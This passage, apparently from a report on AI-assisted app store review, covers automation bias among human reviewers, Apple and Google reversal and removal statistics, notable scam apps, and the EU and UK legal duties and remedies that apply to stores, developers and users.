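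Models have also improved since the studies with human participants. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer models the same two programs that Basque and colleagues had used, and reported the results in *Humans vs. Machines*. Without human help, three of the models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, performed about as well as the best human analysts. Participants in the earlier experiment had used models such as GPT-4o, so its finding that experts gain little may be out of date.

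A person working with one of the newer models may not do better than the model alone. In the pooled experiments on human-AI combinations, adding a person tended to lower accuracy when the AI was already better than the person. The two test programs were also small, at under 500 lines each. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that 2% to 39%, depending on the type, were too large to fit in a model's input, even with room for a million tokens (the short pieces into which models divide text).

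Accuracy on a dataset may also overstate a model's accuracy in an app store because app submitters may try to mislead automated checks. *Automated but Atrophied?* (2025) notes this risk for security tools in general. A store therefore can't treat the model's errors as random.

### Whether expertise protects against over-reliance

Several findings suggest that experts are less prone to automation bias on tasks that match their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and the few that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. The Snapchat moderators also fit this pattern, since they didn't lose accuracy when their labels were wrong.

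However, expertise may not be the reason. Many of the studies that found bias paid online workers by the task, which gave them a reason to hurry and little reason to care about mistakes. An app reviewer with a quota has some of the same motives. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that past findings conflict on whether time pressure increases or decreases people's reliance on automation.

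Professionals also seem to use models cautiously when they have a choice. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a study of 45 security analysts who sent 3,090 queries to a language model over ten months. They mostly asked it to help interpret technical data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. But the queries don't show how often the analysts were right, and an analyst who makes every decision can still rely on a summary that omits the important line.

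Some of the evidence against relying on expertise comes from the same studies that found benefits. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study were experienced professionals, but they still concentrated on the places ChatGPT had pointed out. Basque and colleagues report that vulnerabilities the model invented hindered some of their experts. One expert admitted relying too much on the model to go faster, and said "sometimes it caused me to miss important details".

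Effort may matter as much as knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An expert can check a claim about code with less effort than a novice, which should help. But experts, like the practised fact-checkers, are also right more often on their own, so there are more cases where wrong AI advice could change a correct judgement.

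One possible explanation for these results is that expertise protects better against false claims than against omissions. If an AI summary includes a claim that the budgeting app sends bank messages to a foreign server, an expert can check it against the relevant code. But the expert has no claim to check if the summary omits a second routine that copies the user's contacts. They can recognise that routine only if they read that part of the code, and the summary gives them a reason to read other parts instead.

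This distinction is an inference, since no experiment here compared novices and experts on both kinds of error. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still calls for controlled studies of automation bias among people who review AI-generated code, especially junior and mid-level reviewers.

Until there is such evidence, a store has reason to have its experts examine some apps without seeing the model's output first, including apps that the software had cleared. It would give up less by doing this with experts than with novices, who may need the model's summary to understand an app at all. Experts gained little from such a summary in the only study that compared the two groups.

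## What store records show about wrongful and missed decisions

Neither Apple nor Google publishes how many of its decisions about apps were wrong. Outsiders can see a wrongful decision if the developer appeals and wins, and a missed decision if the store later removes the app. Both companies publish some of these outcomes, partly because EU law requires it. Unlike the experiments, these records come from real stores with working reviewers, but they also include a lot of data unrelated to app review.

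### How often the stores change a decision

The reversal rate is the share of decided appeals or complaints in which the store changes its decision. Apple received 1,337 complaints in the EU in the first half of 2025. It upheld 824 decisions, reversed 179 and had not yet decided 334 cases, so its reversal rate was about 18% (179 of 1,003 decided complaints).

According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), people in the EU made 32,750 complaints about Google Play over the same six months. Google upheld 17,513 decisions and reversed 7,179, a reversal rate of 29%. It counted another 8,276 complaints separately, including cases where the developer had since fixed the problem.

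In the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land, Apple received 828 complaints about removal or reduced visibility. It fully reversed 236 of those decisions and partly reversed 32. It also received 370 complaints about suspended or terminated accounts, of which eight succeeded. PPC Land took these figures from a report that Apple published in August. Apple's *European DSA Recipients of Services Report* refers to that report but does not repeat the complaint figures.

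Apple also publishes figures on appeals against app removals and developer account terminations in its worldwide report for 2025. Its *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* covers complaints under an EU regulation that protects businesses selling through online platforms.

| Store and period | What people contested | Cases | Decisions changed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
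| Apple, EU, January to June 2025 | Any moderation decision | 1,003 decided | 179 | 18% |
| PPC Land on Apple, EU, January to June 2026 | Removal or reduced visibility | 828 received | 268 | 32% |
| PPC Land on Apple, EU, January to June 2026 | Account suspension or termination | 370 received | 8 | 2.2% |
| Apple, worldwide, 2025 | App removal | 26,305 received | 423 | 1.6% |
| Apple, worldwide, 2025 | Developer account termination | 10,127 received | 499 | 4.9% |
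| Apple, EU business complaints, July 2024 to July 2025 | App removal or account termination | 48 received | 5 | 10% |
| Google Play, EU, January to June 2025 | Any moderation decision | 24,692 decided | 7,179 | 29% |

Apple's rates range from 1.6% to 32%, mostly because they cover different kinds of decision. The 18% rate covers complaints about apps, adverts, deleted customer reviews and Apple's responses to reports of illegal content. Customer reviews may also account for much of the 32% rate. In the first half of 2025, Apple removed 8.7 million ratings and reviews in the EU but only 48,205 apps, so a complaint about a "removal" needn't come from a developer.

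The rise from 18% to 32% therefore doesn't show that Apple's decisions got worse. In 2026, Apple changed at least 276 of the 1,652 decisions that people complained about, or 17%. The same calculation for 2025, with undecided cases included, gives 13%. Apple might simply have had fewer cases waiting at the end of the period.

The worldwide figures are the most relevant to app developers, and they're much lower. IBTimes UK reported that Apple hadn't disclosed how often it overturns account terminations, but anyone can calculate a rate from Apple's counts of appeals and restored accounts. Apple says the rates are low because most of the appeals concern apps or accounts it removed for fraud or illegality.

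The rates also vary by country. Apple restored 14 apps after 430 appeals in Canada, or 3.3%, but only 11 after 1,571 appeals in Türkiye, or 0.7%. Apple doesn't give reasons by country, but more of the Turkish appeals may have come from fraudsters, or honest developers there may have found it harder to make their case.

No published worldwide figures show how often pre-release rejections are appealed or reversed, though these rejections far outnumber removals. If Apple rejected the budgeting app and the studio appealed successfully, the case wouldn't appear among the 423 restored apps.

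### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A reversal rate is the share of contested decisions that were overturned, so it depends on who chose to contest them. It differs from an error rate, which is the share of all decisions that were wrong.

A store can appear more accurate without making fewer mistakes, because its reversal rate depends partly on who appeals. Suppose a store removes 10,000 apps and 500 of those removals are wrongful, an error rate of 5%. If 40% of the wronged developers appeal and 10% of the others do, the store receives 1,150 appeals, of which 200 are justified. If it recognises half of the justified appeals, it reverses 100 decisions, and its reversal rate is just under 9%. Now suppose generic replies discourage wronged developers, so that only 10% of them appeal. The store then receives 1,000 appeals and reverses 25 decisions, and its reversal rate falls to 2.5%,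 although its error rate is still 5%.

The apparent error rate of automated moderation can depend heavily on whether successful appeals are divided by closed appeals or by all moderation actions. Google's data on Google Shopping show that people in the EU appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated moderation actions, and that Google overturned 71% of the appealed actions that it closed in the period. The software would seem usually wrong by the first measure and almost never wrong by the second.

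For Google Maps, Google also measured accuracy directly. People checked a random sample of contributions, such as reviews and photos, and agreed with 88% of the software's decisions, which suggests an error rate of about 12%. Neither appeal-based figure is close to that rate. Google reversed 61% of decided complaints about Maps, but only about 3% of its moderation actions there. The comparison isn't exact, because the sample also includes contributions that the software left up, whether correctly or not.

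Google doesn't publish a similar measurement for apps on Google Play. It reports that successful appeals by EU developers reversed less than 1% of automated enforcement actions, but readers may learn very little from that figure. Google took 3.7 million moderation actions on Google Play in the EU in those six months, and people contested about 32,600 of them. If Google calculated the rate from that total, it would have been below 1% even if every appeal had succeeded.

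Most of those 3.7 million actions probably concerned customer reviews, because about 96% fall under spam or "inappropriate and unhelpful" content, and Google blocked only 1.75 million policy-violating apps worldwide in the whole year. Google reports a precision of at least 90% at launch for the software that moderates customer reviews, meaning at least nine in ten of the reviews it flagged broke the rules. It gives no such figure for the software that flags apps.

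### When a reversal isn't an admission of error

A store can also change a decision without having been wrong. Apple's yearly reports on business complaints give a reason for each reversal, which the larger datasets don't. From July 2020 to July 2025, Apple received 211 such complaints and reversed 22 decisions. In 15 of those cases, the developer had addressed a violation, promised improvements or settled a dispute with another company. Apple reversed the other seven because of an investigation or new information that supported the developer.

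The seven are the best candidates for wrongful decisions, though new information doesn't necessarily mean the first reviewer misjudged the information available at the time. If other complaints follow the same pattern, about two thirds of Apple's reversals aren't corrections of its own errors. Google has a separate category for problems that developers have fixed, so its 29% is somewhat better evidence of mistakes. The separate category is also another reason not to compare that figure with Apple's 18%.

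Wrongful decisions can also survive an appeal, because the store reviews its own decisions. A reviewer who hears an appeal might see the same AI suggestion that misled the first reviewer and make the same mistake. Neither company says what its appeals staff see. A low reversal rate could therefore mean that the original decisions were accurate, that many appeals came from fraudsters with no case, or that appeals staff rarely question the original decision.

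In the EU, people can take a dispute to a certified independent body, although it can't impose its decision. These bodies decided 11 Google Play cases in the first half of 2025 and disagreed with Google in six. Google implemented none of those six decisions. People who pursue a dispute that far probably have unusually strong cases, so the result doesn't suggest that Google is wrong about half the time. Apple had one such dispute in the first half of 2025, which was still undecided when the period ended, and none in the first half of 2026.

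### Reviewers and languages

Staffing by language is another clue to where mistakes might occur. Google counted 1,110 people who worked on Google Play content in English, including engineers and product managers who support moderation. It counted 54 in French, 26 in German, and none in seven of the EU's official languages, including Bulgarian and Latvian. Many of these people also work on Google's other services, so the numbers aren't a count of app reviewers. Apple had at least two moderators proficient in every official EU language.

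A reviewer doesn't always need to speak an app's language, because both companies can use translation tools and some violations involve no text. But translation may not be enough to judge whether a subscription offer is misleading or whether the budgeting studio's privacy policy mentions bank messages.

Google Maps provides some evidence that automated moderation works less well in smaller languages. The automated moderation was 93% accurate in English but 72% accurate in Maltese, a difference too large to be due to chance. Google counted no Maltese-language moderators for Maps, so the people who checked the software may have relied on translation. If app review has a similar weakness, developers in small markets would face more wrongful decisions and have fewer reviewers able to spot them.

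### What removals reveal about missed decisions

Developers don't appeal against the approval of their own apps, so evidence of missed decisions has to come from later removals. Apple removed 166,899 apps worldwide in 2025, citing fraud for 90,608 and its clean-up of outdated apps for 72,271. The clean-up removals are weak evidence of missed decisions, because an app can be acceptable when a reviewer approves it and stop working properly years later.

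The nearly 59,000 bait-and-switch apps must make up most of the fraud removals, since Apple cited no other ground apart from the clean-up more than 1,177 times. Whether a reviewer made a mistake with one of these apps depends on how the change happened:

- The developer may have switched the app's content on a server after approval. If nothing in the submitted version revealed the plan, even a careful reviewer couldn't have found it.
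- The harmful function may have been in the submitted version but switched off or hidden. A reviewer who examined the code closely might have found it.
- The developer may have added the function in an update, which Apple also reviews. Approving that update would be a new missed decision.

Apple doesn't divide the 59,000 between these routes. It rejected over 22,000 submissions in 2025 for hidden or undocumented features, so its reviewers do catch some of these in advance. But the two totals can't be combined into a detection rate, because a developer can submit the same app several times and not every hidden feature is fraudulent.

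That leaves around 32,000 fraud removals that weren't for bait-and-switch. Some were probably ordinary apps removed because Apple closed the developer's account for something else, such as buying fake reviews, so they shouldn't all be counted as reviewers' mistakes. Apple also kept nearly 7,800 deceptive apps out of its search results and about 11,500 apps out of its charts. If people could still download the deceptive apps through a direct link, each would count as a missed decision that isn't included in the removals.

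If an app changed in a way no reviewer could have foreseen, the important figure is the time between the change and the app's removal. Apple doesn't publish this figure, which would show how well the monitoring software and the specialists who follow up its flags work together.

### Downloads of removed apps

A single scam app can harm one person or a million, so downloads indicate the potential damage better than the number of apps removed. According to PPC Land, Apple reported 259.8 million downloads of apps that it removed in the first half of 2026. If that figure covers only the EU, as the rest of Apple's report does, it amounts to about 1.7 downloads for each of the App Store's 153 million monthly users there.

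The download total shows that people installed removed apps on a large scale, but not how many people the apps harmed. The average user is unlikely to have installed more than one fraudulent app in six months. The total may include downloads from earlier years, or downloads of outdated apps that had been harmless. In the first half of 2025, the clean-up of outdated apps accounted for about 37,400 of the 48,205 apps that Apple removed in the EU. A few very popular apps could also make up much of the total, since one app with 50 million downloads would contribute almost a fifth of it.

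Google uses a more informative method for YouTube. It takes a random sample of video views, has people check the videos, and estimates what share of views went to videos that broke the rules. In the second quarter of 2025, that share was 0.14% to 0.15%. A store could sample downloads the same way to estimate how often people install apps the store should have excluded. The estimate would be too low if disguised scams fooled the people checking the sample, but unlike removal figures, it would include bad apps that the store hadn't yet found.

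### Scam apps that got through

Individual cases can show where a decision failed, but they are a poor guide to how often decisions fail, because journalists and lawyers take up the cases with large losses or famous names. Most of the recent ones involve Apple, though Google Play has had similar problems. Monsanto (2024), in *Fake trading apps on Google Play and App Store*, reported on fraudulent trading apps that reached both stores as part of a global "pig butchering" scam, in which criminals win a victim's trust before persuading them to invest.

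Many of these apps imitate a company that people already trust. One example is the fake LastPass app of 2024, which Friedman mentions in a passage quoted by Tsai. In April 2026, Apple removed a fake Ledger app, which imitated a company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency. More than 50 people fell victim to it between 7 and 13 April, according to a report quoted by Tsai. iDrop News' *Apple's App Store Is Having a Bad Week* puts the losses at $9.5 million and notes that Apple had approved the app.

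Another case suggests that Apple sometimes has the information it needs to catch a scam but doesn't act on it. In July 2026, three people sued Apple over a fake version of the cryptocurrency app Sparrow Wallet, which they say took $1.8 million from them between May and August 2025. Malwarebytes' *Apple accused of letting fake crypto app steal $1.8 million* (2026) describes their claim that the real app's developer had spent more than a year telling Apple that he had made no mobile version. If these allegations are true, Apple needed someone to act on what the developer had said rather than a better model to find the scam.

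Both cases also point to a possible weakness in similarity matching. Sparrow had no mobile app, and Ledger distributed its official Mac app through its own website, so a tool that compares a submission only with apps in the same store may have had no original to match. A reviewer could have noticed the problem in a minute or two by searching for the company's website, but might not have thought to search if the software had found no match.

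Checking the company behind an app may not be enough either, because scammers can use a legitimate company's identity. *App store scams*, an investigation by the UK consumer organisation Which?, found two fraudulent apps in the App Store published under the stolen identity of a real business, All Amplified Media Ltd. The apps claimed to be VPNs, which hide people's internet traffic from their provider, but were designed to harvest data.

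People can spot other warning signs without technical knowledge. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, examined TabControl, which was about the 12th most popular Safari extension in the App Store. It had glowing reviews dated before its release. Gruber concluded that the developer or a language model had invented them, and called the extension an obvious scam, though he didn't know what it did with people's data. Software could easily have compared the review dates with the release date if someone had programmed it to.

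The rewards app Freecash is harder to classify, because either its removal was wrongful or Apple had missed the violation several times. Apple removed the app in April 2026 for scam practices and misleading marketing, but only after TechCrunch had contacted Apple. A Wired investigation had already led TikTok to take down Freecash's adverts. MacRumors' *Apple Removes Freecash App From App Store After Months of Data Harvesting* (2026) reports that people had downloaded the app 5.5 million times from the two stores in January alone. Its owner, Almedia, denied any deception and pointed out that its apps "regularly pass platform reviews".

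The public accounts don't document what part a model played in any of these cases. Apple's software may have flagged a scam app that a reviewer then approved, overruling a correct suggestion. Or the software may have found nothing, and the reviewer may have felt safe approving the app, which might involve automation bias.

### Disputed removals and terminations

The messaging app Telegram disappeared briefly from the App Store on the night of 3 to 4 August 2026. PPC Land reports that someone had planted illegal content in the app and then reported it anonymously. Apple's guidelines cover content posted by users, so the removal was wrongful only if Telegram hadn't broken them. Apple restored the app quickly, which suggests the removal was at least disproportionate.

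Apple says a person decides every removal. If that happened here, the misleading signal apparently came from an anonymous report rather than a model. A reviewer can be misled by a bad report as easily as by a bad automated flag. But Apple doesn't usually act on reports so readily. In the first half of 2025, it received 2,120 notices of allegedly illegal content in the EU and acted on 496. It is unknown whether software helped process the Telegram report.

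A smaller company may have to wait much longer for an answer. Apple removed Rave, an app for watching films with friends remotely, in August 2025, and Rave sued in May 2026. According to MacRumors' *Apple Highlights App Store Study* (2026), Rave says Apple cited "unspecified allegations of fraud and vague concerns about content moderation". The lawsuit doesn't prove that the removal was wrongful, and the reported reasons don't show whether an AI suggestion contributed to it.

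Wrongful account terminations are even harder to document. IBTimes UK repeats a former App Store Review head's claim that Apple increasingly blocks legitimate developers because it wrongly suspects them of fraud, but couldn't verify it. Apple restored 499 accounts in 2025, which is consistent with some mistakes of this kind, but one year's total can't show an increase.

The clearest examples involve unnamed developers. Between July 2022 and July 2024, Apple reinstated three developers' accounts after technical investigations found evidence in their favour. In the following year, it flagged two more accounts for termination and took down their apps, but an investigation then supported the developers. Apple doesn't say what the evidence was, or whether software or a person had flagged the accounts.

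## Who is answerable in law

A developer whose app is wrongly refused wants to know why and to have someone reconsider, while a user who loses savings to an approved scam wants compensation. The laws described here place duties on the company that runs the store, not on the individual reviewer. Some of those duties depend on whether software "solely" made the decision, so a reviewer's involvement can change the store's duties to a developer, even if the reviewer only confirmed the software's flag.

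### Reasons and complaints under the DSA

The DSA contains the most detailed rules. It allows a store to remove an app by software alone, but the store must explain the removal and involve people if the developer complains.

Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a store to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it removes or demotes content, or closes an account, for breaking the law or the store's terms. The statement must give the facts the store relied on, the law or contract term it applied, and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automated means in making the decision, including whether software detected the content.

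Suppose Apple removes the budgeting app after a tool flags the routine that reads text messages. Apple should tell the studio which term the routine broke and that software detected it. If the reviewer also saw a proposed verdict, Apple should arguably disclose that too, because Article 17 also covers decisions people make with software's help. But Apple wouldn't have to reveal the model's score or how much the reviewer relied on it.

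The largest platforms must pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. Apple's *Independent Audit on the App Store* (2025), by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young (EY), concluded that Apple complied with Article 17 between June 2024 and May 2025. EY inspected a sample of statements and found the required information in them. But the audit defines "precise and specific", the standard for these explanations, as "free from superfluous detail", and Apple was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. A one-sentence template would easily meet this definition, so the positive result is weak evidence that developers could tell what they had done wrong.

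A developer who disagrees with a store's decision has at least six months to complain to the store, free of charge. Under Article 20(6), the store must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This could mean that a person must consider every complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024) published a looser reading, in which people might supervise the system at a high level without examining each case.

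EY tested Apple's compliance by checking whether people had decided appeals manually, whether new staff had passed their training, and whether the review system logged each action with a reviewer's ID and the time. These tests would detect a system that decided appeals without human involvement, but not a reviewer who read the model's recommendation and clicked "uphold". Article 20 doesn't require a different reviewer on appeal or prevent the store from showing the appeal reviewer the same AI suggestion.

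Complaints can also take longer than the audit suggests. The audit defines timely handling as "within 4 days", but Apple reported a median of 15 days to decide complaints in the first half of 2025. The two periods may have different starting points, since elsewhere in the audit the four days run from the end of an investigation. For complaints about suspended or terminated accounts, the median was 503 hours, or about three weeks, in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land.

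Article 21 lets a developer take the dispute to a certified outside body, which must normally decide within 90 days. The developer pays little or nothing, and if the store loses, it pays the body's fees. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the store can ignore the decision, as Google has done.

Developers may also struggle to find a suitable body. Apple's *Redress Rights in Connection with the European Union Digital Services Act* says that some certified bodies handle only disputes about certain social media platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), for example, lists Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube but no app store. The lack of disputes with Apple before certified bodies in the first half of 2026 therefore doesn't show that developers were satisfied. They may also have been unaware of the option or thought a non-binding decision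 wasn't worth the effort.

### Apple's argument that error rates do not apply

Article 15 requires stores to report on their content moderation. If they use automated means, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

In its August 2025 report, Apple argues that accuracy and error rates "do not apply" to the tools that flag customer reviews, because people make the decisions. Apple used the same sentence a year earlier. In both reports, the argument is about ratings, customer reviews and developers' replies to them. According to PPC Land, Apple makes the argument "in each field" about its automated tools in the August 2026 report. If that is right, Apple now also applies it to the tools that flag apps.

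The wording of the DSA weighs against Apple. Article 15 covers "any use" of automated means for content moderation, and Article 3 defines content moderation to include detecting and identifying content as well as acting on it. Using a tool that only flags apps therefore counts as content moderation. Article 15 also lacks the word "solely", which the lawmakers used in Article 20(6) when they wanted a rule to depend on whether a person took part.

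Apple's best textual defence is that Article 15 requires this information "as applicable". Apple could also argue that readers might mistake a tool's false-alarm rate for the share of apps that Apple wrongly removes. If specialists clear every app that the tool wrongly flags, a high false-alarm rate takes up Apple's time but doesn't harm developers. This is a better reason to publish the rate with an explanation, or alongside the error rate for final decisions, than to publish neither rate.

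The human decisions would also help Apple calculate the figure. Suppose a tool flags 10,000 published apps and specialists clear 2,000 of them. By the specialists' judgement, 20% of the flags were wrong. The true share could be higher if specialists accept flags too easily. If 3,500 flags were wrong and specialists caught only 2,000, the logs would show 20% instead of 35%. To estimate the true share, Apple would need a second group to check a sample without seeing the flags.

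The argument fails more clearly for published apps that no tool flags. If the software misses a bait-and-switch app, no specialist decides to leave it up, so Apple can't cite a human decision to argue that the software's miss rate doesn't matter.

Apple's own report also contradicts the argument when it comes to some customer reviews. Apple acknowledges in the footnote on automated measures that software removed some of them without a person deciding, so even by Apple's reasoning, an error rate should apply to those removals. PPC Land reports that Apple now says software alone never removes anything. Apple may have changed its process since 2025, or it may count a person who sets up an automated search as the one who decides.

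EY gave Apple a positive opinion on Article 15, but this doesn't amount to approval of the argument. EY checked that the two reports published during the audit period included information about automation, and that their figures matched Apple's data. It doesn't mention error rates in the procedures it describes, and it stated that it gave no opinion on the design or operation of Apple's algorithmic systems. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, could reach a different conclusion.

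### Developers whose apps were never published

In the example so far, Apple removed the budgeting app after it had gone live. The studio may have fewer rights if Apple refuses the app before publication. Apple describes App Review as taking place before an app becomes "subject to any content moderation decisions". On that view, the DSA's duties to give reasons and handle complaints don't cover wrongful refusals at this stage, which are the most common kind of wrongful decision.

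The text gives Apple some support, because Articles 17 and 20 mostly refer to removing content, disabling access to it or restricting its visibility, and a refused app was never visible. But the definition of content moderation also includes measures that affect a person's ability to provide information through the service, and refusing an app affects that ability.

Apple doesn't draw the line consistently either. Its count of moderation measures includes customer reviews that software blocked before publication. Its complaint figures include cases before the App Review Board, which hears appeals against rejections, although Apple doesn't specify which ones it counts. In the audit, EY examined samples of approved, rejected and escalated apps as evidence that Apple enforced its terms diligently, and looked at appeals against "rejections" when it tested Article 20(6). Apple's handling of refused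 apps therefore helped it pass an audit of a law that, by Apple's own description, may not apply to them. Apple could reply that a company can report extra cases without accepting a legal duty to do so.

Another EU law, the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, protects businesses that reach consumers through online platforms. Its Article 11, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires a free complaint system that handles cases within a reasonable time and in proportion to their importance and complexity. Apple accepts P2B complaints about measures that relate directly to the distribution of a developer's "licensed app", a phrase that better fits an app Apple has accepted than one it has refused. The regulation protects businesses that already offer something through the platform, so a studio with no other app there might not qualify.

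The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to repeal the P2B Regulation, partly because newer laws overlap with it, so a developer should check that it still applies before relying on it. An EU repeal wouldn't affect the UK's own version, which it kept after leaving the EU.

The route best suited to a refused app comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Apple's *Mediation in the EU under the DMA* describes mediation for developers established in the EU who think the App Review Board misapplied Apple's terms on access to the store. The Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution (CEDR) provides the mediators. According to CEDR's *Apple EU Mediation*, the process can end in a binding settlement, without agreement, or when either side withdraws. Developers can use mediation to dispute whether the board applied Apple's terms correctly, but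 not whether those terms are fair.

| Route for an EU developer | Refused new app | Removed app | Who can impose a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Review Board | Yes | Yes | Apple |
| DSA complaint | Doubtful, if pre-publication review isn't content moderation | Yes | Apple |
| Outside body under the DSA | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes | Nobody |
| P2B complaint | Unclear, especially for a first app | Yes, while the regulation applies | Apple |
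| Mediation under the DMA | Yes, after a decision by the App Review Board | Yes, if the dispute concerns access to the store | Nobody, unless both sides sign a settlement |
| Court | Yes, if the developer has a claim under the contract or the law | Yes, on the same condition | The court |

Only a court can force Apple to change its decision, and for a two-person studio a lawsuit may cost more than the app will ever earn.

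### When a risk score is itself the decision

An individual developer may have a further right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a store to avoid this rule by having a reviewer confirm each decision, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21).

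SCHUFA had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

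The Court wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

Suppose one person built the budgeting app and holds the developer account in her own name. A model gives her account a high fraud score, based on her payment details, her past submissions and her links to other accounts, and a reviewer terminates the account. To use the SCHUFA judgment, she would have to establish several things:

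- The score must concern her as a person. A fraud score for her account probably does. A highlighted routine in her code is mainly information about the app, so the judgment fits it poorly.
- The decision must affect her significantly. Losing the account could end her livelihood, but a rejected update that she can fix in an afternoon probably isn't serious enough.
- The reviewer must have drawn strongly on the score. She can't see the reviewer's screen, so she would need Apple's or Google's records to prove it.

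The store would probably reply that SCHUFA involved two companies, while Apple or Google both produces the score and makes the decision, and so can explain both steps. But the Court's main point was that a person's formal power to decide doesn't stop a score from determining the outcome. That seems equally true when one company produces the score and employs the reviewer. The Court hasn't decided such a case involving an app store, so the result is uncertain.

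In the SCHUFA case, the near-automatic refusals helped show that lenders relied on the score, though careful reviewers would also agree with an accurate score nearly every time. A store could therefore defend itself with evidence that its reviewers examine other information and regularly reject scores that turn out to be wrong.

Even if Article 22 applies, a store may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the developer has explicitly consented. Where the store relies on a contract or on consent, the developer can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. She can also ask how the system used her data. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to reach the result. She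 could learn more from this than from the general description of automation that Article 17 of the DSA requires.

Companies can't use Article 22, because the GDPR protects only the personal data of human beings. If the two-person studio is a limited company and its account is in the company's name, a decision about that account isn't, in principle, a decision about either founder. One of them might argue that the score concerned her, for example because the model linked her passport to an account the store had previously closed. Unless that argument succeeds, a developer who sets up a company to limit her liability may also lose the protection of Article 22.

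The EU's AI Act describes the reviewer's problem more directly than any of these laws. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by helping those people stay aware of automation bias. But this duty covers only a fixed set of uses, such as credit scoring, recruitment, policing and safety components of certain products. App review isn't among them, so the duty does not ordinarily apply to the models that flag apps.

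The nearest category is employment, which includes AI that helps decide whether to end a work-related contract. The argument that a solo developer's agreement with Apple is such a contract looks weak, because she sells software through Apple's store and doesn't work for Apple. The category also includes AI that evaluates workers' performance, so if a store in the EU used AI to evaluate its reviewers, that system could be high-risk even though the one that helps them judge apps isn't.

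### Users harmed by an approved app in the EU

The obvious person for a user to sue after losing money to a fake crypto wallet is the fraudster, who is often impossible to find. The store is easy to find, but the DSA gives it substantial protection. Under Article 6, a company that hosts other people's content isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't actually know about. If the victim seeks damages, the company must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or disable access to it.

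Under Article 7, a store doesn't lose this protection solely because it looks for illegal content in good faith, so App Review alone doesn't make Apple liable for what its reviewers miss. Without such a rule, a store might be legally safer if it never checked apps.

But in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), decided under the law that preceded the DSA, the Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose its exemption if it plays an active role, for instance by optimising how sellers present their offers or by promoting them. Apple and Google also recommend and rank apps, so the victim of a scam app they had featured could argue that they played an active role. Whether a court would agree probably depends on what the store did for that particular app.

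AI suggestions could also affect what a store knows. Suppose a model highlights password-stealing code in a fake wallet app, and a hurried Apple reviewer approves the app anyway. A victim could argue that Apple was aware of facts from which the theft was apparent. Apple could reply that a flag is only a suspicion, especially if most such flags are false alarms. The victim's argument would be much weaker if the model had found nothing. A more capable model could therefore expose a store to more liability if reviewers ignore its correct warnings. The DSA doesn't specify how courts should treat such flags.

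Reports from outsiders can establish knowledge more clearly. Under Article 16, a notice establishes knowledge if a diligent company could identify the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. It might well be enough for the real developer of a wallet to write that he has no mobile app and that the one in the store is an imitation. In a US lawsuit, three people have accused Apple of ignoring such warnings about the fake Sparrow Wallet.

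Anyone who reports an app this way should also receive a reply. EY found that for three months between September and December 2024, Apple failed to email confirmations or decisions to people who had reported illegal content. Apple found the problem in January 2025 and sent the missing emails. The finding concerns the emails, so it isn't evidence that Apple failed to look into the reports.

Even if the store lost the exemption, the victim would still need a claim under national law, such as negligence, and would have to show that the store's failure caused the loss. Article 54 of the DSA also lets people seek compensation for harm caused by a breach of the DSA. A developer could use it too if the store hadn't given reasons for its decision and this had made it impossible to appeal in time.

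The Commission can act without waiting for a victim to sue. It has asked Apple how the company deals with fraudulent content and financial scams in apps, which prompted MacRumors' *Apple Calls Out EU for Contradictory App Store Rules Under DSA* (2025). Such an inquiry can lead to a fine or changes in how Apple reviews apps, but it doesn't compensate the people who lost money.

### Voluntary commitments in the UK

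In the UK, the voluntary commitments that Apple and Google made to the CMA in 2026 explicitly cover refused apps. They give a developer whose app is refused a clearer procedure than the DSA does.

In its commitments to the CMA, Google (2026) agrees to explain every rejection and to give appeals to a reviewer with relevant expertise "who was not involved in the initial enforcement decision". This reviewer first checks whether the app broke a rule and, if it did, whether the penalty was appropriate given the seriousness of the violation and the developer's record. Google doesn't state in the commitments whether this reviewer also sees the original flag.

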